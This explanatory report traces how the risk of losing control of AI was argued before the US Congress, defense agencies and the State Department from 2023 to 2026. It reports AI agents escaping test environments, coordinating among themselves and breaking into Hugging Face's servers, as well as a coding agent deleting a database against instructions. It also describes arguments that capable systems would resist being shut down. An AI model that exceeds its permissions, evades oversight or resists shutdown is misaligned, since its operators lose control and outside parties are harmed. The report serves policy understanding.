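# AI loss of control as a national-security threat: how the warning was put to the US Congress and defense agencies, 2023 to 2026

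## What loss of control means and who in Washington hears about it

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or operate it, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers, company heads, contractors and advisory commissions brought it to the US Congress and to the agencies that handle defense and foreign affairs. They increasingly called it a threat to national security, grouping it with espionage, weapons and the rivalry with China.

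### What the term covers

Under this definition, loss of control requires both that a system act against its maker's wishes and that the maker be unable to correct it or take it offline. A chatbot that invents a court case meets only the first condition, because its maker can still do either. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) separate control from alignment, the degree to which a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. They argue that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and that developers with good enough safeguards might still control a misaligned one. Most warnings about loss of control are therefore about two failures at once, a system with the wrong aims and safeguards that do not hold.

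Official and expert texts define loss of control very differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, applies the term only when a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the action plan that the contractor Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department, reserves it for a future system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The plan is referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar, defining loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix,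 Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares this definition with the other two.

The broadest wording comes from Congress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill for federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" lists seven alternatives, any one of which is enough. A system that subverts a shutdown mechanism qualifies, but so does one that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended.

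These definitions differ on whether loss of control includes a fairly small accident in which a coding agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks on its own) wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues at the safety research group Apollo Research conclude that the European definition covers this case but that the one in the 2025 edition of the Safety Report does not, because regaining control was simple. The senators' definition plainly covers it. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date", and under looser readings even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically counts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people can lose some degree of control to systems far below superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly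 everything).

Stix and colleagues fear that this looseness will lead officials to raise false alarms over small events and miss real early signs, so they propose a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate economic damage. They call events below about $1.4 billion in damage "deviation." That figure is a threshold the Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control exceeds that threshold, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control covers events as severe and permanent as human extinction. They partly concede a weakness in the scale. They used the same damage estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to interrupt, so their plot cannot distinguish an enormous harm that ends quickly from a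 smaller one that nobody can end.

The two-part definition falls between these extremes. It requires more than a broken rule, but the loss of control need not be permanent, so an episode that ends after a week can count. It excludes passive loss of control, the Safety Report's term for people relying on AI for so many decisions that their oversight fades without any system resisting them.

Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers some who think them implausible and others who take human extinction seriously as an outcome. In February 2026, the report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents lost track of longer tasks. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that would help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation.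 Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", which they stress is a judgment on the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior outside the laboratory, and the newest systems in the sample date from mid-2025.

### Three problems that are easy to confuse with it

Weaponization means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and the AI does what they tell it to do. Policymakers in Washington often group weaponization and loss of control under the heading of catastrophic risk, the chance of harm from either source on the scale of mass casualties or worse. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, discussed the two together in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026). She wrote first about AI that "escapes human control", then about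 users in China, Russia and Yemen who had tried to develop weapons with an American model. She then described a single piece of legislation that would keep the technology under human control and stop dangerous foreign actors from abusing it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists weaponization by an adversary and loss of control as separate adverse incidents.

Weaponization and loss of control need different remedies. Screening customers and refusing dangerous requests may stop someone who wants to make a poison, but won't stop a system from misbehaving inside its developer's own laboratory. The one real overlap is that someone could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, a possibility the Safety Report raises. This would start as weaponization and also become loss of control once the system stopped following instructions from even the person who released it.

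A rival can also steal a model, or build an equally good one. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file has most of what the developer had. Harris and colleagues worry that poor security at the leading AI companies would let an adversary steal the weights and turn the systems against US interests. The developer would lose exclusive possession of the model, but the model would still do what its new holders want, and the remedies are better security and counterintelligence.

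Part of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Stix and colleagues found that US defense documents already use "loss of control" for an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, for lost or stolen information, and for mishaps in air combat. An official who has spent a career with such documents may well take a warning about losing control of AI as a warning about spies. But a rival's possession of an AI model would not prevent it from escaping human control, since a Chinese laboratory could lose control of its own model.

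Defense officials also ask how much human judgment must go into a weapon's use of force, which is a separate question about what commanders choose to delegate. A drone that selects its own targets is under control if its commander wanted it to do so and can recall it, however objectionable the arrangement. An accounting program that resists every attempt to shut it down is out of control, even if it has no connection to weapons. The two questions overlap in practice. The Safety Report lists three features of an AI system's surroundings that bear on the risk of losing control: how critical the systems it works with are, what access it has, and what it has permission to do. Armed forces that delegate more to AI raise the risk on all three counts.

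### One break-in under four descriptions

An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers could be an example of any of these problems. The best-known real case occurred in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Agents got out of their isolated environments and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and code.

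OpenAI's staff had set the agents hacking exercises and run them with reduced safeguards, but nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is the company's own account, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the evidence on OpenAI's premises, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise describes agents that coordinated the intrusion among themselves over several days.

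OpenAI eventually stopped the agents. After a security alert on July 19, its staff began stopping the test runs. The next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face, and they later quarantined the weights of the model most responsible. But the agents had broken into Hugging Face about eight days before the alert, and one OpenAI team had noticed some of the underlying behavior in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had the means to stop the agents all along but did not know that it needed to. A developer in that position cannot reliably stop its system, even though it has the means to.

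The incident was a brief, reversible loss of control under the two-part definition. It also met several of the seven alternatives in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. It did not meet the Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control within days of noticing. It was probably a deviation on the Apollo scale, unless the damage turns out to be far larger than OpenAI has described. A senator who says that AI has already escaped control and a scientist who says that it has not may therefore agree on all the facts of the case and differ only on the definition.

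Unlike the laboratory studies, the episode shows agents acting against a real target. It also weakens the February judgment that agents could not sustain long operations, although these agents did so by pooling their work, and OpenAI thinks none of them would have got as far alone.

Small changes to the facts would have made it a different problem.

| Version of the break-in | Who directed it | Who could have stopped it | What it is |
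|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test leave their environment and enter another company's servers | Nobody chose the target | The developer, once it noticed | Loss of control |
| A criminal gang orders an agent to enter the servers | The gang | The gang, or the developer by cutting off its account | Weaponization |
| A foreign intelligence service enters the servers and copies a model's weights | The foreign service | The company's security staff | Theft by a rival |
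| A commander sends an agent against enemy servers and lets it pick the targets | The commander | The commander and the chain of command | A question of human judgment over weapons |

### Who hears the warning, and what each can do

Senate and House committees hold hearings and write bills. A hearing puts claims on the public record and lets members press witnesses on camera, but it has no binding force, and invited witnesses can decline to appear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at a September 2026 Senate hearing on "rogue" AI, according to its chairman, Hawley (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The hearing closed without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

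A bill becomes law when both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. It first has to get out of committee, and the committee that hears a warning may not be the one that holds the bill. The Senate sent the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, but the September hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026), took place in a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

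The House and Senate armed services committees have a stronger tool. Each year they draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets US defense policy. Congress reliably passes it, so members add provisions to it that would stall on their own.

Advisory commissions can only study and recommend. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000. Its mandate, which appears with its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), is to monitor the national-security implications of trade and economic relations with China, report on them every year, and recommend laws or administrative action where appropriate. A warning about AI therefore has to concern China to reach the commission.

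The State Department conducts diplomacy, including any talks with other governments about AI. It also pays for outside studies, which do not necessarily represent its policy. The Gladstone action plan, for example, opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect the views of the department or the US government. The Defense Department decides which AI systems the armed forces buy and under what conditions they use them. The intelligence agencies gather information on foreign AI programs and brief the president and Congress on threats, but they have no power to regulate American AI companies.

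All these bodies also hear the China argument, the claim that the United States must not slow AI development because China would then take the lead. People who make this argument see a limit on American developers as a security risk, whatever danger the limit is meant to address.

### Four marks of how far the warning got

A warning can be famous and change nothing, so it helps to ask separately about four things.

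1. *Someone stated it to officials*, in testimony, a commissioned study or a briefing.
2. *Officials repeated it* as their own view. Blackburn's article meets this mark. A senator's polite question to a witness does not.
3. *A public body recommended action on it.* The body has to be a committee, a commission or an agency. A contractor's recommendations count only as a statement, even when a department paid for them.
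4. *A binding rule named it.* That means a statute, a regulation or an order that someone must obey. A bill in committee falls short, and so does a voluntary pledge by companies.

To count toward any of the marks, a warning has to be about loss of control itself. A rule against AI-assisted bioweapons or a recommendation to guard model weights may be sensible, but these address weaponization and theft. The marks can be met in any order, and elsewhere before Washington. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 already includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, must identify, respond to and report.

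## Testimony to Congress, 2023 to June 2026

Congressional hearings are the easiest part of this history to check. Committees publish transcripts, so anyone can see who warned of what, how senators replied, and whom a committee chose to invite. The choice of witnesses matters because it sets the range of opinion at the hearing. A transcript is much weaker evidence that a witness persuaded anybody. Senators often ask questions to make their own points, and one who sounds alarmed at a hearing may already have been alarmed before it.

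Many committees held hearings that touched on AI in these years. Three hearings in 2023 and two in 2026 show how senators with quite different jobs responded to the warning about loss of control.

### April 2023: the Armed Services Committee considers a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the letter cited fears that advanced AI might threaten humanity. MeriTalk also reported that at an armed services hearing on March 30, Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, warned against a pause.

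Senators discussed the letter on April 19, when the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee met to hear how AI could improve the Defense Department's work. The transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2023), lists three witnesses, none of them from the institute behind the letter. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the armed forces. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military, and Josh Lospinoso was chief executive of Shift5, which works on the security of weapons systems.

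Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". He then asked whether other countries would ever agree to stop, and what the United States would lose by slowing down while Congress worked out a policy.

All three witnesses opposed a pause, for somewhat different reasons. Matheny thought a verifiable international pause would be close to impossible to broker, and he was unsure that democracies could use the time well. Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from the ground lost to an adversary. He was also troubled that Beijing had already said generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not enable the overthrow of the state. If Chinese models became the world's standard, those constraints would spread with them. Lospinoso expected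 adversaries to keep developing AI during a pause, so the United States would lose its say over the ethics of military AI and fall behind in its applications.

This was nearly the complete China argument, but it doesn't bear on whether the letter was right about the danger, since a pause could be unworkable even if the danger were real. Rounds had asked about the downsides of a pause, so the witnesses could answer him fully without saying whether they thought AI might escape human control.

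Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Matheny named new cyber weapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defenses. He thought the most likely source was a model that someone had stolen from the United States or built with American chips. He added that the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to fix their own cybersecurity. Lospinoso worried about the Chinese government's vast collection of personal data, and Sankar about whether the country had the will to adopt AI quickly enough. None of these answers was about losing control of AI. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, mentioned robots being in charge, but only to say that he was no "robot apocalypse guy" before he talked about jobs.

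Sankar also described AI models in a way that makes loss of control sound remote. He said they are brittle, seeming more than human inside their sweet spot and becoming "moronic" just outside it. On this view, the danger is that people will trust a system that fails without warning. That is a serious hazard in a weapon and a good reason for rigorous testing, but brittleness alone does not amount to loss of control, because an operator can take a failed system out of service.

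Matheny asked for more regulation than the other two. He wanted a licensing regime for large models, and he wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over private industry, to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. He also proposed research on controls built into AI chips to stop anyone from developing large models without security safeguards, and on general methods for testing systems before release. Most of these measures would also help against loss of control, but he justified them almost entirely as protection against theft and misuse.

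Matheny also connected safety to competition with China. He said allies were looking to the United States for guidance, and that a country with good guardrails would win more of them over. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked the witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 or 60 days. He wanted Congress not to repeat the mistakes it had made with the internet.

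### May 2023: Altman asks for a license

Four weeks later, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal was its chairman and Hawley its senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. The official record is *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

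Blumenthal gave Altman an early chance to talk about loss of control by reading out a sentence in which Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman accepted the suggestion and talked about employment. He said GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and that people had a great deal of control over it.

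Marcus told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what it was. When Blumenthal gave him another chance to answer, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he named none of them.

Altman came closer to the subject of loss of control when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, intentionally or not, use AI to kill everyone. Kennedy asked for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses. He also proposed safety tests that models must pass before release, with independent audits of the results. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape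 "into the wild". Kennedy's scenario was about what people might do with AI, while Altman's test was about what a system might do by itself, and neither man remarked on the difference.

Altman's answers to other senators filled in the proposal:

- *Who would need a license.* The law could set a threshold by the amount of computing used to build a model, which would be easy to apply. Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He wanted lighter rules for startups, researchers and open-source developers.
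- *When it would matter.* He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing less for the models of 2023 than for the approach to AGI.
- *What would happen abroad.* He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, as a precedent for a global body. Because the United States had power over the supply of advanced chips, he thought it could set standards that other countries would have to join.

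Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the scheme to licensing nuclear power plants, and Altman agreed that a regulator should be able to put a company out of business. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

Several people at the hearing doubted that licensing would work. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but change little, and burden small companies so heavily that only big ones survive. Hawley thought the industry would end up controlling the agency, as he said had happened in Washington for a century, and preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that companies' scientists would "run circles" around any agency without money and expertise of its own. He also observed that industries tend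 to support regulation in general but oppose specific rules. Altman's support committed him to little that day, since he was describing a framework and had no bill to accept or reject.

Montgomery argued against regulating the technology itself. She described AI as a tool that had been around for a long time and said the systems of the time were "within our control". She argued that harm came when someone used the tool on people, in hiring, lending or elections, so the strictest rules should apply to the riskiest uses. She said regulators already had authority in those fields, and waiting for a new agency might delay action against real harms. Under questioning she conceded that some tools might need a license and that the existing regulators lacked resources. Hirono objected that the same general-purpose system could write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to sort the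 technology by use. Regulating by use also does little about a system that misbehaves before anyone has put it to use.

Marcus thought AGI was not that close, perhaps 50 years off, and that the systems of 2023 were poor at reasoning and planning. He still worried about their unreliability and about what might happen as people connected them to other things. Auto-GPT, a program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code, frightened him. He wanted outside reviewers to approve such products before release, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 bears out his concern about giving AI systems access to networks, which people in 2023 could share without accepting his timetable.

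Near the end, Marcus said the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He didn't think the technology posed such risks yet, but he wanted regulators to prepare for systems with a larger effect on the world. Altman called the focus on current risks appropriate and asked for time to discuss the later ones, which he said might not be very far away.

### China as an objection to the license

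At the May hearing, Altman argued for a licensing agency but also helped make the main case against it, competition with China. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what dangers a new agency would bring, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He believed that the United States could both lead and help set global rules, but he did not say how strict the agency could be before it slowed industry that much.

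Graham told Altman that no world organization would get this right unless it did something about Chinese research. Altman replied that the controls need not come from a world organization, so long as they had global effect.

The pause letter then drew the same reaction as in April. Hawley asked each witness about it. Marcus had signed it, though he took it "spiritually, not literally" and thought the real need was to hold back mass deployment until developers could show that a product was safe. Altman said that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, its next major model, but he rejected a fixed pause because nobody could say what would follow the six months. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must meet, and expected that some finding would eventually require a stop. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal said that adversaries were moving ahead and that he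 would be "very, very worried" about "a flat stop sign". Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that there was no body that could enforce a pause, and Marcus agreed with him that "nobody's pausing".

Marcus answered part of the China argument. He said research has to keep pace with foreign rivals, but releasing a product to 100 million people is a separate decision. A company could offer a system to one million or ten million people, find the problems, and fix them before expanding. This is a good reply to the claim that any limit on AI companies helps China, because a smaller launch doesn't restrict research. It is less useful against loss of control. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a limit on public release would not have applied to them.

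Shortly before the senators turned to the pause letter, Blumenthal told the hearing, "We haven't dealt with national security." As a member of the Armed Services Committee, he knew of many classified briefings on AI, and he described the threats from adversaries as real and urgent. Much like Rounds, he was thinking of foreign powers. In May 2023, then, the chairman most interested in loss of control still treated it as separate from national security.

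### July 2023: researchers put loss of control to the senators

The same subcommittee met again on July 25 and heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two scientists who had been warning about loss of control. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent much of the previous decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The witnesses' statements appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

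Blumenthal, the subcommittee chairman, raised loss of control in his opening remarks and presented the warning as his own view. He said that the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary", and that the image of an out-of-control machine copying itself held people's attention. He proposed a regulatory agency that would also fund research into countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". His examples were a system that resists being turned off and an AI that decides to answer a nonexistent attack with nuclear weapons.

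Amodei described bias and misinformation as present risks, misuse of AI in science and engineering as a medium-term risk, and truly autonomous models that might threaten humanity as a long-term risk. He used his few minutes to discuss the medium-term risk because it combined "imminence and severity".

Amodei based his case on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that people can't find through Google or in textbooks, which helps to keep the public safe. The study found that AI tools could already supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that they might supply all of it within two or three years, which he called "a grave threat to U.S. national security". Senators had to take the finding largely on Anthropic's word because the company had run the study itself,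 and the forecast assumed that progress would continue in a straight line.

The head of Anthropic used the phrase "national security" for bioweapons and mentioned loss of control only once, as a problem for later. This was sensible, since a committee can picture a terrorist with a poison and Anthropic had a study to present. But it meant that the best-connected witness on the panel used the phrase that carries the most weight in Washington for weaponization and not for loss of control.

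Bengio listed loss of control among the future risks of AI that surpasses people. He distinguished harm that people cause on purpose from harm that results when a system develops strategies at odds with human values. He had changed his mind about the timing. He said top researchers had once placed human-level AI decades or even centuries away, but many now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. Five years, he said, would be too short to prepare. He asked for licenses, independent audits, and a large increase in safety research. He also wanted secure laboratories to develop defenses against "rogue AIs" because, he said, no regulation would be perfect.

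Russell gave the fullest explanation of why control might fail. Engineers used to build systems they understood, he said, but they now train networks with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters whose internal principles remain a mystery. A system trained to pursue a fixed objective will pursue it even when the designers have described it badly. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The problem is worse with large language models because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in the process. If such systems become more powerful than their makers, the makers can no longer simply correct a badly specified goal. Alan Turing had said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control, and Russell compared humanity's response to receiving an email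 from aliens announcing their arrival and sending back an out-of-office reply.

Russell's main example was social media. Companies trained algorithms to maximize clicks, and in his account the algorithms learned to manipulate users and polarize societies. This is a good illustration of a badly chosen goal but weaker evidence about control, because the companies could have changed the algorithms whenever they wished. The other half of his argument depended on systems that didn't yet exist, so he could support it only by reasoning about what greater capability would bring.

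His proposals were unusually concrete. He asked for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, a power to recall from the market any system that breaks the rules, and a mandatory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents met the first of his conditions for the kill switch when they broke into Hugging Face's computers, though a developer has to notice a break-in before it can use the switch.

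All three witnesses offered some answer to the idea that safety means falling behind. Amodei's came closest to the China argument. He said the United States should protect its supply of advanced chips and the models stored on company servers, because a secure lead would give it "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. On this view, export controls and safety rules support each other. The argument depends on how long the lead is and whether the government would use it to be cautious.

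Bengio wanted the laboratories working on defenses to operate under several governments, to reduce the chance of an arms race. Russell denied any real tradeoff between safety and innovation, arguing that a system that harms people "is simply not good AI". This is hard to dispute as a long-run claim, but someone who fears China would say that a rival could gain a military advantage from an unsafe system well before it failed.

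Blumenthal accepted the urgency and then turned to the 2024 election, and the witnesses spent the next part of the hearing on deepfakes and disinformation. Hawley had said at the start that his nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves, and he asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. The hearing later returned to existential risk. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as dwelling on that subject to a surprising degree. The post comes from a community that already cared about existential risk, but even its author had expected to collect only a handful of quotations.

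The two senators presented the hearing to the public differently. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* puts his warning about what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it" directly under the headline. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) leads with the role of big technology companies, the security of AI supply chains, and jobs moving overseas. Its summary of his questions barely indicates that two of the three witnesses had warned about machines escaping control.

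Yet two years later Hawley introduced, with Blumenthal, the testing bill that names loss of control. Blackburn, who also sat on the subcommittee, had spent her turn in May 2023 asking Altman how OpenAI would pay songwriters, and by 2026 she was writing about AI that escapes human control. The transcripts establish only that Hawley and Blackburn had an early chance to hear the argument from people who could explain it. Neither senator's questions in 2023 show a change of mind, and the many events since then may also have influenced them.

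The subcommittee heard its next panel on September 12. The witnesses were Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, William Dally, and a law professor, Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Instead of the two scientists who had pressed the case about control in July, the panel had two executives, Smith and Dally, from companies that sell AI and the chips it runs on. The next day the Senate majority leader held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a separate series of meetings on AI.

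### May and June 2026: the race with China takes the floor

By the spring of 2026, AI systems had become much more capable, and the Defense Department was putting them into weapons. On May 19, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee questioned Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, about science and technology priorities for the next year. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes the session in detail.

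Its chairman, Joni Ernst of Iowa, asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up with the department's work on them, a question close to loss of control. The department was asking to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, from $225 million to $55 billion. It was also adding AI-driven targeting to the drones, at a pace that she said the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate".

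Michael said that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries could now do and what the United States had learned from fighting in Iran. He gave the example of space-based interceptors that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, which leaves a person little time to decide. He expected the rules to change more often in future and to recognize different levels of risk. Ernst had asked whether oversight had fallen behind the machines, and Michael treated the rules chiefly as something to adapt to the threat. Both were discussing how much commanders should delegate. In the exchanges the column reports, nobody asked what would happen if a system stopped doing what its commander wanted.

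Michael's warning about China did involve unsafe AI. He said Chinese developers were copying American models by distillation, which trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and then removing the guardrails, so that someone could use the copy as a cyber, biological or chemical weapon. He put the American lead at six to twelve months and hoped to extend it through chips, power, innovation and investment. In 2023 Amodei had hoped to use that lead for safety standards, but Michael spoke only of making it longer. He discussed missing guardrails only as a misuse risk, although a model without them might also be harder for its Chinese owners to control.

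Senators from the other party also pressed him on China, without asking for more caution at home. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, couldn't understand why the administration was letting China buy Nvidia chips better than any it already had. She also objected to the department's quarrel with Anthropic, whose systems the military services were using. Michael said that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out uses the department wanted, including battle management and weapons development. Both sides of that dispute assumed that the AI would do as people told it, and disagreed about who should set the limits.

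On June 11 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reports that the hearing centered on competition with China and that members of both parties wanted to keep the American lead. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the chairman, said the country must not let China or any other adversary gain an edge in AI. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for America's future. Lawmakers and witnesses called for "responsible innovation", but they used the phrase to argue that America should lead the next stage of AI.

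Comparing this hearing with the Judiciary hearings of 2023 doesn't show that the Senate had lost interest in loss of control, because the Banking Committee deals with finance and housing, and its chairman had put American dominance in the hearing's title. The Armed Services hearings are a better comparison because the same committee held both. In 2023 its members worried that a pause would let China catch up, and in 2026 they worried that chip sales and copied models would. In both years the discussion of danger was mainly about what an adversary might do with the technology.

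## The Gladstone AI action plan for the State Department

Most of the people who warned Congress about loss of control were giving opinions they already held, but in 2022 the State Department paid a contractor, Gladstone AI, to study the danger. Gladstone published its action plan, *Defense in Depth*, on March 11, 2024. Harris and colleagues had talked to people inside the leading AI companies and proposed a full legal program that included criminal penalties. Critics attacked both the evidence and the program.

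### A four-person firm and a nonproliferation bureau

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded an AI company in 2016 and took it through Y Combinator, a startup program that Sam Altman then ran. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview about the plan, Jeremie Harris traced his concern to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. He and his brother thought the principle behind it would keep working as models grew, so they expected capabilities to advance very quickly. They started Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, and began briefing the government in 2021.

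Officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were serious but said another office was responsible for them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late in 2021 the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Public records date the commission to November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bureau had sought the report before most of Washington was thinking about AI.

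Gladstone spent thirteen months on the plan and delivered it on February 26, 2024. In Egan's CNN story, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, a State Department official confirmed that the department had commissioned the plan, but repeated the plan's disclaimer that it does not speak for the government. Headlines that week accurately called it a government-commissioned report, but readers could easily mistake that for a government finding.

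### Why competition raises both risks

Harris and colleagues begin by noting that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others have said they intend or expect to build AGI by the end of the decade or sooner. The plan defines AGI as a system that can outperform people in every economically and strategically relevant domain, including making long-term plans that would work in the real world. Harris and colleagues argue that such systems create two catastrophic risks.

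The first risk is weaponization. Advanced systems could help people design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or control swarms of armed robots. In one of Gladstone's examples, a person types a single command to crash the North American electric grid and gets back a plan good enough to do it.

The other risk is loss of control. The action plan argues that AGI built with current techniques may be impossible to control and may act against people by default. It predicts that a sufficiently capable system would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it could not accomplish its goal while off. This reasoning applies to any system that pursues a goal competently, even one that is not conscious and does not hate people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. The plan's summary cites a 2019 paper, *Optimal policies tend to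 seek power*, which works out a mathematical version of the idea for simplified environments. Edouard Harris had studied the same question in simulations, and Gladstone released a tool called POWERplay that estimates how useful each situation is to an AI agent for reaching its goals.

Competition between laboratories makes both risks worse. The first company to reach AGI may collect most of the economic rewards, so every laboratory has an immediate reason to build faster. Some laboratories work on safety and security out of genuine concern, but that work brings in little money. A laboratory in a hurry may guard its weights badly, and a thief could then use the model as a weapon. It may also train a system before its staff know how to control it.

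The spread of the technology adds to both risks. The more organizations that can build or run an advanced model, the more likely it is that one of them is malicious or careless, and much of this spread is permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and Edouard Harris told TIME that users can cheaply strip the safeguards from such a model. A country that has acquired advanced chips, or learned to make them, keeps the chips or the knowledge.

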